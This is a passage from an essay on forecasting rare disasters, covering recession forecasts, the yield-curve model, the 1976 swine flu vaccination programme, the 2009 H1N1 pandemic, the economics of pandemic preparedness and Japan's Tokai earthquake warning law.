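| "Recession" every year | 153 | 0 | 1,153 | 0 | 0.88 |
| "No recession" every year | 0 | 153 | 0 | 1,153 | 0.12 |
| A 12% chance every year | – | – | – | – | 0.10 |
| Consensus, April of the year before | 5 | 148 | 8 | 1,145 | 0.12 |
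| Consensus, October of the year itself | 118 | 35 | 33 | 1,120 | 0.05 |

The third row is the base rate, which is how often recessions happen. If someone gives the same probability *p* every year and the base rate is *b*, the score is

***b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)²**

The first part of the formula comes from not knowing which years will have a recession, and the second from choosing the wrong constant. A person who always thinks the average wait is two years gives a 39% chance every year and would score 0.18 here, worse than someone who never expects a recession. Nobody in 1992 knew that the base rate would turn out to be 12%, but any constant between 0 and 23% would have scored better than never expecting one. To score better than the first part alone, a forecaster has to give different probabilities in different years.

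### The recession that was due by October 2023

In July 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 38%, as Fortune (2022) reported. On 17 October its modellers, Anna Wong and Eliza Winger, raised the figure from 65% in their previous update to 100%, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Forecast for Recession Within Year Hits 100%* (2022). A separate survey of 42 economists, which BNN Bloomberg reported with the model's result, put the chance at 60%, up from 50% a month earlier.

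Three weeks before the midterm elections, the House Ways and Means Committee's *Bloomberg Forecast* (2022), a page on the committee's website, announced a "100 Percent Chance of Biden Recession" within a year. It also quoted the model's figures for shorter periods, which were 73% within eleven months and 25% within ten. Together, these figures imply a 75% chance that the recession would begin in the last two months of the twelve-month window. Few economists would claim to predict the timing of a recession that precisely.

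No recession came, and *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) finds essentially no sign of one at any time from 2022 to 2025. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) tests a different detection algorithm on periods it was not trained on. The algorithm detected all six recessions in those periods but also wrongly classified the job market slowdown of 2023–2024 as a seventh.

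On this one forecast, the Bloomberg model has a Brier score of 1, the surveyed economists 0.36 and someone who gave the 17% base rate 0.03, where lower is better. The model's 100% forecast was wrong because it left no chance of avoiding a recession. The economists' 60% may still have been sound, since one outcome is a small sample. Even so, someone who had trusted the economists and the base rate equally should have cut the odds in the economists' favour by about half.

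The model used 13 economic and financial indicators, which may have been part of the problem. *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve*, from the Boston Fed, explains that recessions have different causes, so a factor that drove one may be little help in predicting the next. A model with many indicators can fit past recessions closely but predict new ones badly.

In autumn 2022, forecasters at Claremont McKenna College raised their estimate of the chance of a recession but declined to predict one within a year, partly because employers were still hiring quickly. They noted that output had fallen in each of the first two quarters of 2022, which met the definition of a recession that Fortune gave its readers. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which dates US recessions, instead looks for a significant decline across the whole economy, including jobs and incomes. People could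 therefore disagree about whether a recession had already happened, as they can about whether AGI has already been achieved.

### The recessions that economists missed

The consensus forecasts in An and colleagues' study made the opposite error. In April of the year before a recession, they predicted falling output in only 5 of the 153 cases, and the average forecast was growth of about 3%. They predicted 14 of the recessions by that October and 84 by April of the recession year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly. In a broader comparison reported by BNN Bloomberg (2019), the economist Andrew Brigden found that even in the spring of the same year, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter as many slumps as occurred.

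An and colleagues offer three kinds of explanation:

- **Information.** Data arrive late, models are poor, and some recessions follow shocks that nobody could have foreseen.
- **Incentives.** A forecaster may lose more reputation by wrongly predicting a recession than they would gain by correctly predicting one.
- **Habit.** People break bad news to themselves slowly, and revise their forecasts in small steps.

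Forecasters also miss booms. Even in December of a boom year, their growth forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. Fear of spreading gloom can't explain that, so An and colleagues lean towards a lack of information. They also find that forecasters who have just revised a figure tend to revise it again in the same direction, which fits the third explanation. But their statistical test shows no clear sign of this in recession years, when it would matter most.

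A single growth forecast leaves out some of what economists knew. An economist who sees a 30% chance of recession and has to publish one figure will usually publish a positive one, because growth is still more likely. If a recession follows, she will appear to have missed it. The consensus's score of 0.12 therefore partly reflects the use of point forecasts, and the same economists might have scored better if they had published probabilities.

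Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, found that recessions and problems with public finances were more likely in countries where earlier growth forecasts had been too optimistic. They used a statistical method meant to separate cause from coincidence, and their result suggests that overly optimistic forecasts can help to cause these problems as well as fail to predict them.

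### A forecast from two interest rates

The New York Fed publishes a probability of recession every month. Its model has one input, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds minus the rate on three-month bills, averaged over a month. Long-term rates are usually higher, and when short-term rates rise above them, economists say the yield curve has inverted.

There are good reasons to expect a recession after an inversion. A central bank that wants to lower inflation raises short-term rates, which slows the economy. Investors who expect a slowdown also expect rates to fall later, which holds down long-term rates. Estrella and Mishkin, in *The Yield Curve as a Predictor of U.S. Recessions*, found that the gap between the two rates predicted recessions two to six quarters ahead better than other indicators did.

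The formula is

**probability = *F*(−0.5333 − 0.6330 × gap)**

where the gap is in percentage points and *F* is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Long-term rate minus short-term rate | Chance of recession twelve months later |
|---|---|
| +2 points | 4% |
| +1 point | 12% |
| 0 | 30% |
| −1 point | 54% |
| −2 points | 77% |

The output is the chance that the economy will be in recession in the month one year after the reading, not the chance that a recession will start within that year. News reports often treat the two as the same.

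*The Yield Curve as a Leading Indicator* (Estrella and Trubin, 2006) reported that the yield curve had inverted before all six recessions since 1968, with no false signals in the monthly averages. Daily figures were less reliable, since the curve was inverted on 100 days in months when it was not inverted on average. The curve also inverted before the recessions that began in 2007 and 2020, though the 2020 signal was probably luck, since investors could hardly have foreseen a pandemic.

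The yield curve inverted again in October 2022. NBC Los Angeles reported that a recession should have arrived by mid-2024, and the model still gave a 56% chance of one for June 2025. The only earlier false signal came in the mid-1960s. Counting both false signals, its signals have been correct about eight times out of ten.

The economist Menzie Chinn listed four possible explanations for why the predicted recession had not appeared on his blog, Econbrowser (2024). It might have begun without showing up in early data, it might still be coming, the model might be wrong, or the country might have been lucky, since the model had never put the probability of recession at 100%. Later data ruled out the first explanation. The second is reasonable for a while, because the delay between inversion and recession varies, but anyone who keeps giving it every year is making a rolling assumption.

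Chinn also tried other versions of the model in Econbrowser's *Recession Probabilities in Light of the Ever-Receding Recession*. The plain version gave the highest odds of a recession. Two alternatives, including one that removed the extra return investors demand for holding long-term bonds, never passed 50%, though it is easier to find the better model after the event.

Liberty Street Economics shows how much depends on the choice of model. In April 2025, a yield-curve model gave a 51% chance that a recession would start within a year, with a 68% confidence interval from 39% to 64%. A variant with one more input gave 75%, with an interval from 67% to 82%. No recession started within the year. The two intervals don't overlap, and each accounts for the small number of past recessions but not for the possibility that the other model is better.

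### The odds in late 2026

The yield curve is no longer inverted. In November 2025 long-term Treasury yields were 0.22 points above short-term ones, and the New York Fed calculated a 25% chance of recession for November 2026. By July 2026 the gap was 0.78 points, and the New York Fed's *Probability of US Recession Predicted by Treasury Spread* (2026) gives 15% for July 2027. The bank estimated the formula from data ending in 2009, so the recent false signal has not changed it. In October a similar model, the Cleveland Fed's *Yield Curve and Predicted GDP Growth*, put the chance of recession in a year at 10.6%, down from 12.3% in August.

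Neither model uses share prices, and AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. The consultancy Capital Economics expects the S&P 500 to be 17% below its October peak at the end of 2027, and expects AI investment to fall in 2028 and drag down the economy (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). Another consultancy, Oxford Economics, warned of a "deep and painful" recession (Pringle, 2026, *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*). Capital Economics gave years and amounts, so anyone can check its forecast at the end of 2027 and 2028.

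However, none of the four warning signs in EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) pointed to a recession on 13 November, and unemployment matched its lowest level in a year. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) describes a poll that asked macroeconomists when the next recession would start, and the most common answer was 2029 or later. The economists thought the most likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Chinn notes that technology companies make up between a third and a half of the S&P 500, so such a collapse might be hard to tell apart from a stock market crash. Large technology companies plan to invest $500 billion more than in 2026, and he can easily imagine their financing running into more trouble than current forecasts allow for.

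So the published odds of a recession in the coming year are close to the base rate, even after a fall in share prices. Samuelson's joke was about such falls, which are sometimes followed by a recession.

### Protection that needs no forecast

Some protection works whenever a recession comes. Automatic stabilisers are taxes and benefits that adjust by themselves as people's incomes change. A worker who loses her job pays less income tax and starts receiving unemployment benefit, so she can keep buying groceries and paying rent. This happens without an economist predicting the recession or parliament holding a vote. The government pays mostly when a recession arrives, by borrowing more. The stabilisers also have smaller drawbacks in ordinary years, since higher taxes weaken the reward for working and generous benefits may lengthen some people's job searches.

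Bank capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Many regulators make banks hold a buffer of extra capital in normal times and let them use it in bad ones. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached Britain, the Bank of England cut one such buffer from 1% of banks' risk-weighted assets to zero so that banks could keep lending. It could do this without having foreseen the pandemic because it had already required the buffer. Shareholders' money usually costs banks more than borrowed money, so borrowers may pay slightly more for loans, even in good years.

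Late in his life, Samuelson thought that policies of this general kind had worked. He quoted the economist Victor Zarnowitz, who had counted six major depressions in the United States in the seven decades after 1870 and no comparable declines in the half-century after the 1930s and the Second World War. Samuelson gave some of the credit to governments' willingness to counteract slumps. This evidence is suggestive at best, because governments also intervened deliberately many times, the economy changed in other ways, and he was speaking before the 2008 financial crisis.

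Whether a constant precaution beats acting on a forecast depends on what the precaution costs and how early people have to act. Suppose a country can buy protection for a year that would prevent the loss from any recession that year. It can buy protection every year, never, or only when the consensus forecast is for falling output. An and colleagues' counts show which policy would have been cheapest at each ratio of the protection's cost to the loss it prevents.

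| Latest date to decide | Protect every year if the ratio is below | Follow the forecast if the ratio is between | Never protect if the ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 11% | 11% and 38% | 38% |
| October of the year before | 11% | 11% and 44% | 44% |
| April of the year itself | 6% | 6% and 76% | 76% |
| October of the year itself | 3% | 3% and 78% | 78% |

If protection costs 5% of the loss and takes more than a year to arrange, the country should keep it in place all the time. Waiting for the April forecast would cost more than twice as much, because that forecast misses 148 of the 153 recessions. Following the forecast would be cheaper than constant protection if the country could wait until October of the forecast year and still prevent the whole loss, but by then much of the damage has usually happened.

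A finance ministry that keeps up this protection acts every year as if it believed the economist who always predicts a recession. A 12% chance of recession is enough to justify the cost, even if the ministry doesn't believe her. The ministry still needs to know roughly how often recessions happen. If they came once in fifty years instead of once in eight or nine, protection priced at 5% of the loss would cost more than it saved.

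## Pandemic preparedness between alarm and neglect

Severe pandemics are much rarer than recessions, so a government that prepares for a pandemic may spend money for decades without using what it bought. Governments have tended to spend heavily when an outbreak frightens them and to cut back once the fear fades. Health officials therefore have a reason to act quickly while they have the public's attention, as American officials did in 1976 on very little evidence.

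### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the flu at the camp was that winter's ordinary kind, but on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta reported swine flu in four of the men, including the one who had died.

*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's response from interviews and official files. It explains that experts thought a virus similar to swine flu had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 20 million people worldwide, including half a million in the United States. That earlier virus had rarely infected people since the 1920s, so few Americans under 50 would have antibodies. By early March, investigators had found 13 sick soldiers and signs that up to 500 had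 caught the swine flu virus, but no spread outside the camp.

Many experts also thought a pandemic was nearly due. In February, within a day of the CDC's discovery, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the New York Times that pandemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which pointed to another in 1979. The idea lasted long after 1979. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) quotes a 2005 article from the same newspaper suggesting that the world might be due for another pandemic, 37 years after the last one.

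### How 2% became "will"

On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on vaccination met to discuss Fort Dix. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, but they told Neustadt and Fineberg this only afterwards. At the meeting they agreed that a pandemic was possible and didn't argue about how likely it was.

| Date in 1976 | Who | How they described the danger |
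|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of the advisers, privately | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Gerald Ford, to the press | A "very real possibility" of an epidemic |
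| July | Theodore Cooper, the senior health official, to Ford | Possible, with a probability that is "unknown" |

Mathews had merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg suspect that some advisers would have given both the same probability. If so, the chance of another 1918 was between 1 in 2,500 (2% of 2%) and 1 in 25 (20% of 20%).

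Mathews had asked for the probability, and an official had told him it was unknown. He took this to mean more than zero. He thought that was enough to force the government to act, because no politician could tell voters after a disaster that the chance had been only 2% or 5%.

By July nobody had found another case anywhere in the world for months, and most specialists thought the odds of a pandemic were falling every week. Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed. Cooper said a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so Ford carried on. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a probability described as "unknown" can't be lowered when new evidence comes in.

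If one of Ford's advisers had put the chance of a pandemic at 10% in March and expected half of all new pandemics to be apparent by July, the quiet months should have lowered that estimate to about 5%. Without a number, the advisers renewed their March assumption in July, much like a planner who always thinks the event is two years away.

### One decision instead of two

In his memo, Sencer asked for a single decision to make enough vaccine for everyone and to inject all 213 million Americans within three months. Only the decision to make the vaccine was urgent. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they usually did at that point, they couldn't restart production for several months.

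Ordering the vaccine was easy to justify. Sencer estimated that the whole programme would cost $134 million. Even at a 2% chance of a pandemic, that was worth spending if the vaccine would prevent more than $6.7 billion of losses. But the injections could wait for more evidence. One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, and nobody answered him.

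Sencer's staff had already rejected storing the vaccine. An injection took two weeks to give immunity, and in that time flu could spread through a whole city and reach others by plane. Officials also thought the public would blame the government for doing nothing if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

On 24 March Ford asked a room of scientists for a show of hands, and all of them supported the programme. One later regretted not saying that the government should wait for proof of a real threat. Ford announced the plan that afternoon, flanked by Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines. Three weeks later he signed a law providing $135 million.

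The programme then ran into one problem after another:

1. **Insurance.** Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. Congress agreed in August that people should sue the government instead, after a deadly new disease in Pennsylvania had briefly looked like swine flu. (It was Legionnaires' disease.)
2. **A late start.** Injections began on 1 October instead of in the summer.
3. **Coincidental deaths.** Three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after their injections. The vaccine was not to blame, but nine states suspended vaccination for a time.
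4. **A real side effect.** In November doctors began to report vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is sometimes fatal.

The government stopped vaccinating on 16 December, after reaching more than 40 million people in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. Early figures suggested that vaccination made Guillain-Barré syndrome eleven times as likely, though the risk was only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that means roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths. That autumn the country had only one case of swine flu that investigators couldn't trace directly to pigs.

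### What a trigger would have changed

Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have ordered the vaccine at once but started injections only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a stated size. No second outbreak came, so there would have been no mass vaccination, and the vaccine would have paralysed nobody. This plan would have saved little money, because $100 million of Sencer's $134 million was for the vaccine itself.

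Waiting would have been more dangerous if the pandemic had come. Even at the rate of its best week, when it vaccinated 6.4 million people, the programme would have needed 33 weeks to reach everyone. Sceptical state officials claimed they could have planned and finished the job within two months of a new outbreak, because everyone would have moved faster once they saw the danger. They may have been right, since Congress passed the insurance law within days of the scare in Pennsylvania, but their claim was never tested.

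Sencer, whom the next administration replaced, defended the programme thirty years later in the article he wrote with Donald Millar, who had worked on it at the CDC. They argue that officials should prefer overreaction to underreaction when lives are at stake. The programme cost less than $500 million in 2006 money, and a pandemic would have cost vastly more. If swine flu had spread, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the risk of paralysis. They also note that after the first outbreak in the spring of 1918, widespread flu didn't follow until late summer, so a few quiet months in 1976 were weak evidence that no pandemic was coming.

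This is a good defence of making the vaccine but a weaker defence of injecting it, and Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate. Their claim that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic is less convincing, because the memo Sencer wrote in 1976 gives the 1918 death toll as its second fact.

Neustadt and Fineberg thought the damage to the CDC's reputation was serious but mostly limited to journalists, doctors and politicians. A television reporter told them that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency the press trusted, and they expected people to accuse the agency of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. They admitted that nobody had good information about the wider public, and that millions may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time.

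### The disputed pandemic of 2009

In April 2009 another new flu virus, H1N1, appeared in North America. On 11 June the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic, and this declaration obliged governments to buy vaccine under some contracts. The pandemic turned out much milder than officials had feared. CIDRAP's *Fineberg* gives estimates of 105,700 to 395,600 deaths, a toll similar to that of a fairly mild ordinary flu season, although more of the victims were young and so lost more years of life.

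Critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm. Paul Flynn, a British politician who investigated for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, complained of distorted health priorities, wasted public money and needless fear in *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010). A statement from the assembly quoted his view that WHO had "vastly overrated" the danger (PACE, 2010). *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, by the journalists Cohen and Carter (2010), examined financial ties between WHO's advisers and drug companies. Two Canadian doctors quoted in Inside Story had the less sinister explanation that WHO had stuck too rigidly to plans it had made in advance.

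WHO appointed a committee to review its performance. Fineberg, the co-author of the swine flu study, chaired it. In WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the committee found no evidence for the most serious accusation, that companies had influenced WHO's decisions. It also concluded that WHO had waited to declare a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions.

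They also thought the early fear was reasonable. Of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill, and 41% of those 58 died. In August 2009 scientific advisers to the US president described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate, but governments had to order vaccine long before that estimate existed. The planners had spent years preparing for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections.

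Fineberg's committee criticised WHO for secrecy. WHO had kept the names of its emergency advisers confidential for more than a year, and six of them had declared possible conflicts of interest. In May 2009 it had also removed a statement from its website that pandemics cause "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", without telling anyone. The committee decided that WHO could reasonably deny having changed its definition, because its guidelines had never explicitly required a pandemic to be severe. This seems generous, because WHO had said in its 1999 guidelines that it would declare a pandemic once a new virus was spreading between countries and serious illness and death were likely in at least one group of people.

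By 2009, WHO's decision to declare a pandemic depended only on how far a virus had spread. The right amount of vaccine to buy also depended on how dangerous the virus was, which WHO had no consistent way to measure. The committee recommended that WHO start measuring the severity of every flu epidemic so that it would have practice before the next pandemic.

### Did the false alarms weaken the response to COVID-19?

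There is only suggestive evidence that the swine flu responses of 1976 and 2009 made governments slower to react in 2020. France is the clearest case. In 2009 its government ordered 94 million doses of H1N1 vaccine, but fewer than one in ten people took it, and the health minister was ridiculed for years for overspending. The state held well over a billion face masks at the time, but by early 2020 it had only about 117 million surgical masks. The ridicule may have discouraged her successors from replacing old stock, but masks had also expired, and a change of policy had made employers responsible for buying their own.

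South Korea's experience suggests the opposite. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020, it was testing for COVID-19 on a large scale within weeks. This suggests that people who warn about pandemics don't always lose credibility when the worst doesn't happen. It doesn't show that false alarms are harmless, because MERS was a real disaster for South Korea, though a small one. To isolate the effect of the 2009 dispute, researchers would have to compare countries where it was bitter with similar countries where it was not.

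### Money after each scare

The cycle of alarm and neglect is older than either episode. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, American officials before 1976 mostly planned for a pandemic only after someone detected a new virus, even though the Surgeon General had set out a preparedness framework in 1960.

Congress has since paid for preparation and response largely in bursts:

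| Year | What people feared | Emergency money from Congress |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Swine flu | $135 million |
| 2005–06 | H5N1 bird flu | $6.1 billion |
| 2009 | H1N1 flu | $7.7 billion |
| 2014 | Ebola | $5.4 billion |

Meanwhile, routine funding shrank. Federal grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, before adjusting for inflation. Similar grants for hospitals fell by almost half. Emergency money can buy vaccine and protective equipment, but it can't quickly produce experienced laboratory staff, who also need salaries between emergencies.

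Governments have behaved in much the same way internationally. Countries had agreed that by 2012 they would build basic systems for detecting and reporting outbreaks. When WHO asked about their progress, only 128 of 194 replied, and as few as 10% of those had everything in place. In 2011, Fineberg's committee proposed an emergency fund of at least $100 million. WHO's members created one in 2015, after Ebola had killed more than 11,000 people.

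COVID-19 brought by far the largest burst of spending, and cuts followed again. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the kind that manufacturers had produced fastest in 2020. The administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have ended the hospital grants.

### From old epidemics to a yearly loss

A planner who uses a distribution doesn't have to ask whether a pandemic is coming soon. *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2022) explains that severe pandemics are so infrequent that researchers need centuries of data, but medicine has changed too much for them simply to count past disasters. Marco Marani and colleagues (2021) collected records of epidemics since 1600 and measured the intensity of each one, which is the number of deaths divided by the length of the epidemic and the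 world's population. They found that the relationship between the numbers of smaller and larger epidemics had stayed stable, so researchers can use smaller epidemics, which are frequent enough to count, to estimate how often a very large one should come.

Marani and colleagues put the chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at about 2% a year. For one as intense as the 1918 flu, the yearly chance ranged from 0.3% to 1.9% over the centuries they studied. They also warned that extreme epidemics could become up to three times as likely in the coming decades, as more diseases pass from animals to people.

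If the chance is 2% every year, the world has a 33% chance of another such pandemic within 20 years and about a 50% chance within 34. The yearly chance is no lower just after a pandemic, and no higher after a long quiet period, when Kilbourne's eleven-year pattern implied that one was "due".

The exceedance probability for a given size is the yearly chance of an event at least that large, and an exceedance curve plots this probability against size. To express the risk in money, a planner also needs the loss at each size. The figures in this example are invented.

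| Loss of at least | Yearly chance | Chance that the loss falls between this row and the next | Contribution to the average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5% | 3% | $30 billion |
| $10 trillion | 2% | 1.5% | $150 billion |
| $50 trillion | 0.5% | 0.5% | $250 billion |
| **Total** | | | **$430 billion** |

The third column comes from subtracting each yearly chance from the one above it. The example counts every loss at the bottom of its range, so the true average would be higher. With a continuous curve, the planner adds up the whole area underneath it:

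**expected yearly loss = ∫ P(loss ≥ *x*) d*x*, for *x* from 0 upwards**

More than half of the expected loss comes from a disaster that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year. A government that plans only for the most likely kind of year, or even the most likely kind of epidemic, would leave out most of that loss. The size of the disaster is also the hardest part to estimate, because there are so few examples.

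### What vaccine factories are worth before a pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, puts the expected loss from future pandemics at more than $700 billion a year, based on estimates of their frequency and harm. The loss includes deaths, lost output and harm to children's education. In present value, which gives less weight to losses further in the future, the total is nearly $18 trillion. Glennerster's 2022 slides gave $800 billion a year, so the figure is sensitive to the details of the method.

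As a rough check, the losses from COVID-19 suggest that an estimate of $700 billion a year is not excessive. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2022), a summary of the research from the University of Chicago's BFI, puts the lost output at nearly $14 trillion and the future wages lost through school closures at over $10 trillion. A 2% yearly chance of losing $24 trillion is an expected loss of $480 billion a year, before counting any deaths or any worse pandemic.

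The world took more than two years to produce enough COVID-19 vaccine for everyone who wanted it. Glennerster and colleagues propose spending $60 billion in advance on factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year to keep them ready. Manufacturers could then make enough of a new vaccine for 70% of the world's people within six months. They expect a net gain of more than $500 billion compared with waiting until a pandemic arrives.

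The figures leave a good deal of room for error. A yearly loss of $700 billion with a present value of $18 trillion implies a discount rate of about 4%. At that rate, $5 billion a year for ever is worth $125 billion today, so the whole programme costs about $185 billion. It would pay for itself if it prevented just over 1% of the expected losses. A net gain of $500 billion means total benefits of about $685 billion. If benefits fall in proportion to the number of pandemics, the programme would still break even with pandemics only 27% as frequent as the model assumes.

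Other errors could matter more. Scientists might not find a vaccine for the next virus, or the factories might be the wrong kind to make it. Governments might also stop paying. If the chance of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is 2% a year, the odds are about 4 in 5 that ten years will pass without one. A government that built the factories and abandoned them after a decade would therefore probably have spent the $60 billion without getting the main benefit.

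### Right about the danger, short of money

COVID-19 vindicated people who had warned about pandemics for years. In 2011 WHO's review committee called the world "ill-prepared" for a severe flu pandemic or any similar emergency, and Fineberg repeated the warning in 2014. He and his colleagues wrote that pandemics would keep coming and that nobody could predict when, where or how severe the next flu pandemic would be. They did not say that one was always a year or two away. The arrival of COVID-19 in 2020 was good evidence for their view of the danger, but it did not support the idea that a pandemic is always close.

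The people who calculated expected losses were not much better at getting money either. Before COVID-19, the economist Larry Summers worked on such an estimate with Victoria Fan and Dean Jamison, and he publicised it in *Using the lessons of economics to stop global pandemics before they start*. They put the expected loss at about $500 billion a year, not far from the later figures, but governments still entered 2020 without the factories.

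One reason is that idle factories earn little. Glennerster, Che and colleagues, in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, point out that manufacturers often have too little incentive to build extra capacity or work faster, so governments have to pay them to. Each government might prefer to let another pay, but Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain more than $60 billion from its own programme even if no other country joined in.

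Alarm has a better record of raising money. Ford got $135 million in three weeks for a pandemic that most of the experts thought unlikely. But alarm didn't help him decide when to use the vaccine, and it doesn't always raise money. In September 2021, when COVID-19 was still killing more than a thousand Americans a day, the White House proposed spending $65 billion to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress funded little of it.

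## Institutions built in haste around an expected date

A law or agency created in alarm can last for decades, long after the emergency money runs out. Lawmakers who expect a disaster within a year or two have good reason to consult fewer people, give officials emergency powers, and write rules only for the technology and companies that already exist. Every month of hearings is a month without protection, and there seems to be no time for new technology or companies to appear. These lawmakers also see little point in deciding what should happen if the date passes. If they are wrong about the date, the country may be left with emergency powers and outdated rules that nobody has the job of reviewing.

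But a crisis also creates political opportunities that don't last. Suppose a hurried law would prevent 40% of some harm, and a more careful law a year later would prevent 60%. If there is only a 50% chance that lawmakers will still be interested in a year, waiting for the careful law would prevent 30% of the harm on average, so they should pass the hurried one now. This assumes that they can improve it later, which Japan found hard to do.

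### The earthquake that could come at any time

The Nankai Trough is an undersea trench off Japan's Pacific coast, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. Great earthquakes in 1944 and 1946 ruptured much of it, but not its eastern end, in the Tokai region between Tokyo and Nagoya. That section had last ruptured in 1854. In *Two grave issues concerning the expected Tokai Earthquake* (2004), the seismologist Kiyoo Mogi recalls pointing out this gap in 1969. In 1976 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a junior researcher at the University of Tokyo, warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could strike directly beneath the region at any time. His warning received wide coverage and frightened residents, especially in Shizuoka Prefecture.

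Parliament passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act in June 1978, less than two years later. NISTEP, a Japanese science-policy institute, says the government based its map of the expected earthquake on Ishibashi's theory. According to the Nippon Foundation, engineers installed seismographs and strain gauges throughout the region, and the Japan Meteorological Agency monitored them around the clock.

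The law assumed that the ground would give a clear signal before the earthquake:

1. The agency notices something unusual in the data.
2. A committee of seismologists decides whether an earthquake is imminent.
3. The head of the agency tells the prime minister.
4. The prime minister consults the cabinet and warns the public to expect the earthquake within three days.

After a warning, bullet trains would stop. Expressways, banks and department stores would close, hospitals would turn away outpatients, and schools would send children home. Tokyo would be cut off from Nagoya and Osaka. Mogi compares this shutdown to martial law and doubts that Japan could have kept it up for more than a few days.

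### A committee that could answer only yes or no

Mogi joined the committee when it began and became its chairman in 1991. He thought that very few past earthquakes had given unmistakable warning signs. There were no reliable records of the Tokai section rupturing by itself, so nobody knew what signs to expect. If the data were unclear, the committee could either shut down central Japan for what was probably a false alarm, or say nothing and risk missing the earthquake.

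In 1987 he proposed a milder warning, under which trains would slow down instead of stopping, and banks and hospitals would stay open. Officials replied that they could act only on a definite answer. He resigned in 1996 to draw attention to the problem. The government began to revise its plans in 2003, the first major change in 25 years.

Haste may explain why the original law had only one level of warning, but it can't explain why officials kept it that way for so long after their own adviser suggested a remedy. A fixed review date would have forced them to defend the design, just as it would have forced British officials to defend the Ten Year Rule.

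The preparations, which included plans to stop trains within hours, also left out the decision to build nuclear reactors meant to run for decades in the same area. In May 1970, seven months after Mogi's first warning, Chubu Electric applied to build a nuclear power station at Hamaoka, near the centre of the expected earthquake. Four reactors had opened there by 1993. Mogi says that neither the company nor the government ever asked him about the site.

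### Earthquakes somewhere else

An opinion piece in The Japan Times (2017) points out that no prime minister ever issued the warning. The great Tokai earthquake has not come in the fifty years since Ishibashi warned of it. Elsewhere in Japan, an earthquake killed about 6,400 people in and around Kobe in 1995, and the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 left more than 18,000 people dead or missing in the north-east.

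Robert Geller, an American seismologist at the University of Tokyo, had long argued that nobody could predict earthquakes. A month after the 2011 disaster, he called on the government to tell the public so, scrap the Tokai system and repeal the law, according to the AFP news report *Japan's seismologists blinded to March 11 quake* (2011). In *The 'Imminent' Nankai Trough Mega Quake*, Geller (2019) rejects both predictions, which say whether an earthquake will happen in a given place and period, and forecasts, which give a probability. On his map of earthquakes since 1979, the regions that the government rated most dangerous have been quiet, while Kobe, the north-east and Kumamoto, which it rated lower, have had disastrous earthquakes.

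The map is weaker evidence against forecasts than it looks. Suppose one region has an 80% chance of a great earthquake within thirty years and forty others have a 3% chance each. On average, the forty would have 1.2 such earthquakes between them, more than the one dangerous region, so disasters in "safe" places are likely even if every probability is right. Fifty years without a great earthquake in Tokai also don't prove that Ishibashi was wrong about the danger. If the chance had been 2% a year, there would have been a 36% chance of no great earthquake in that time. Geller's objection to the alarm system is much stronger, because the system depended on a signal that nobody had shown to be reliable.

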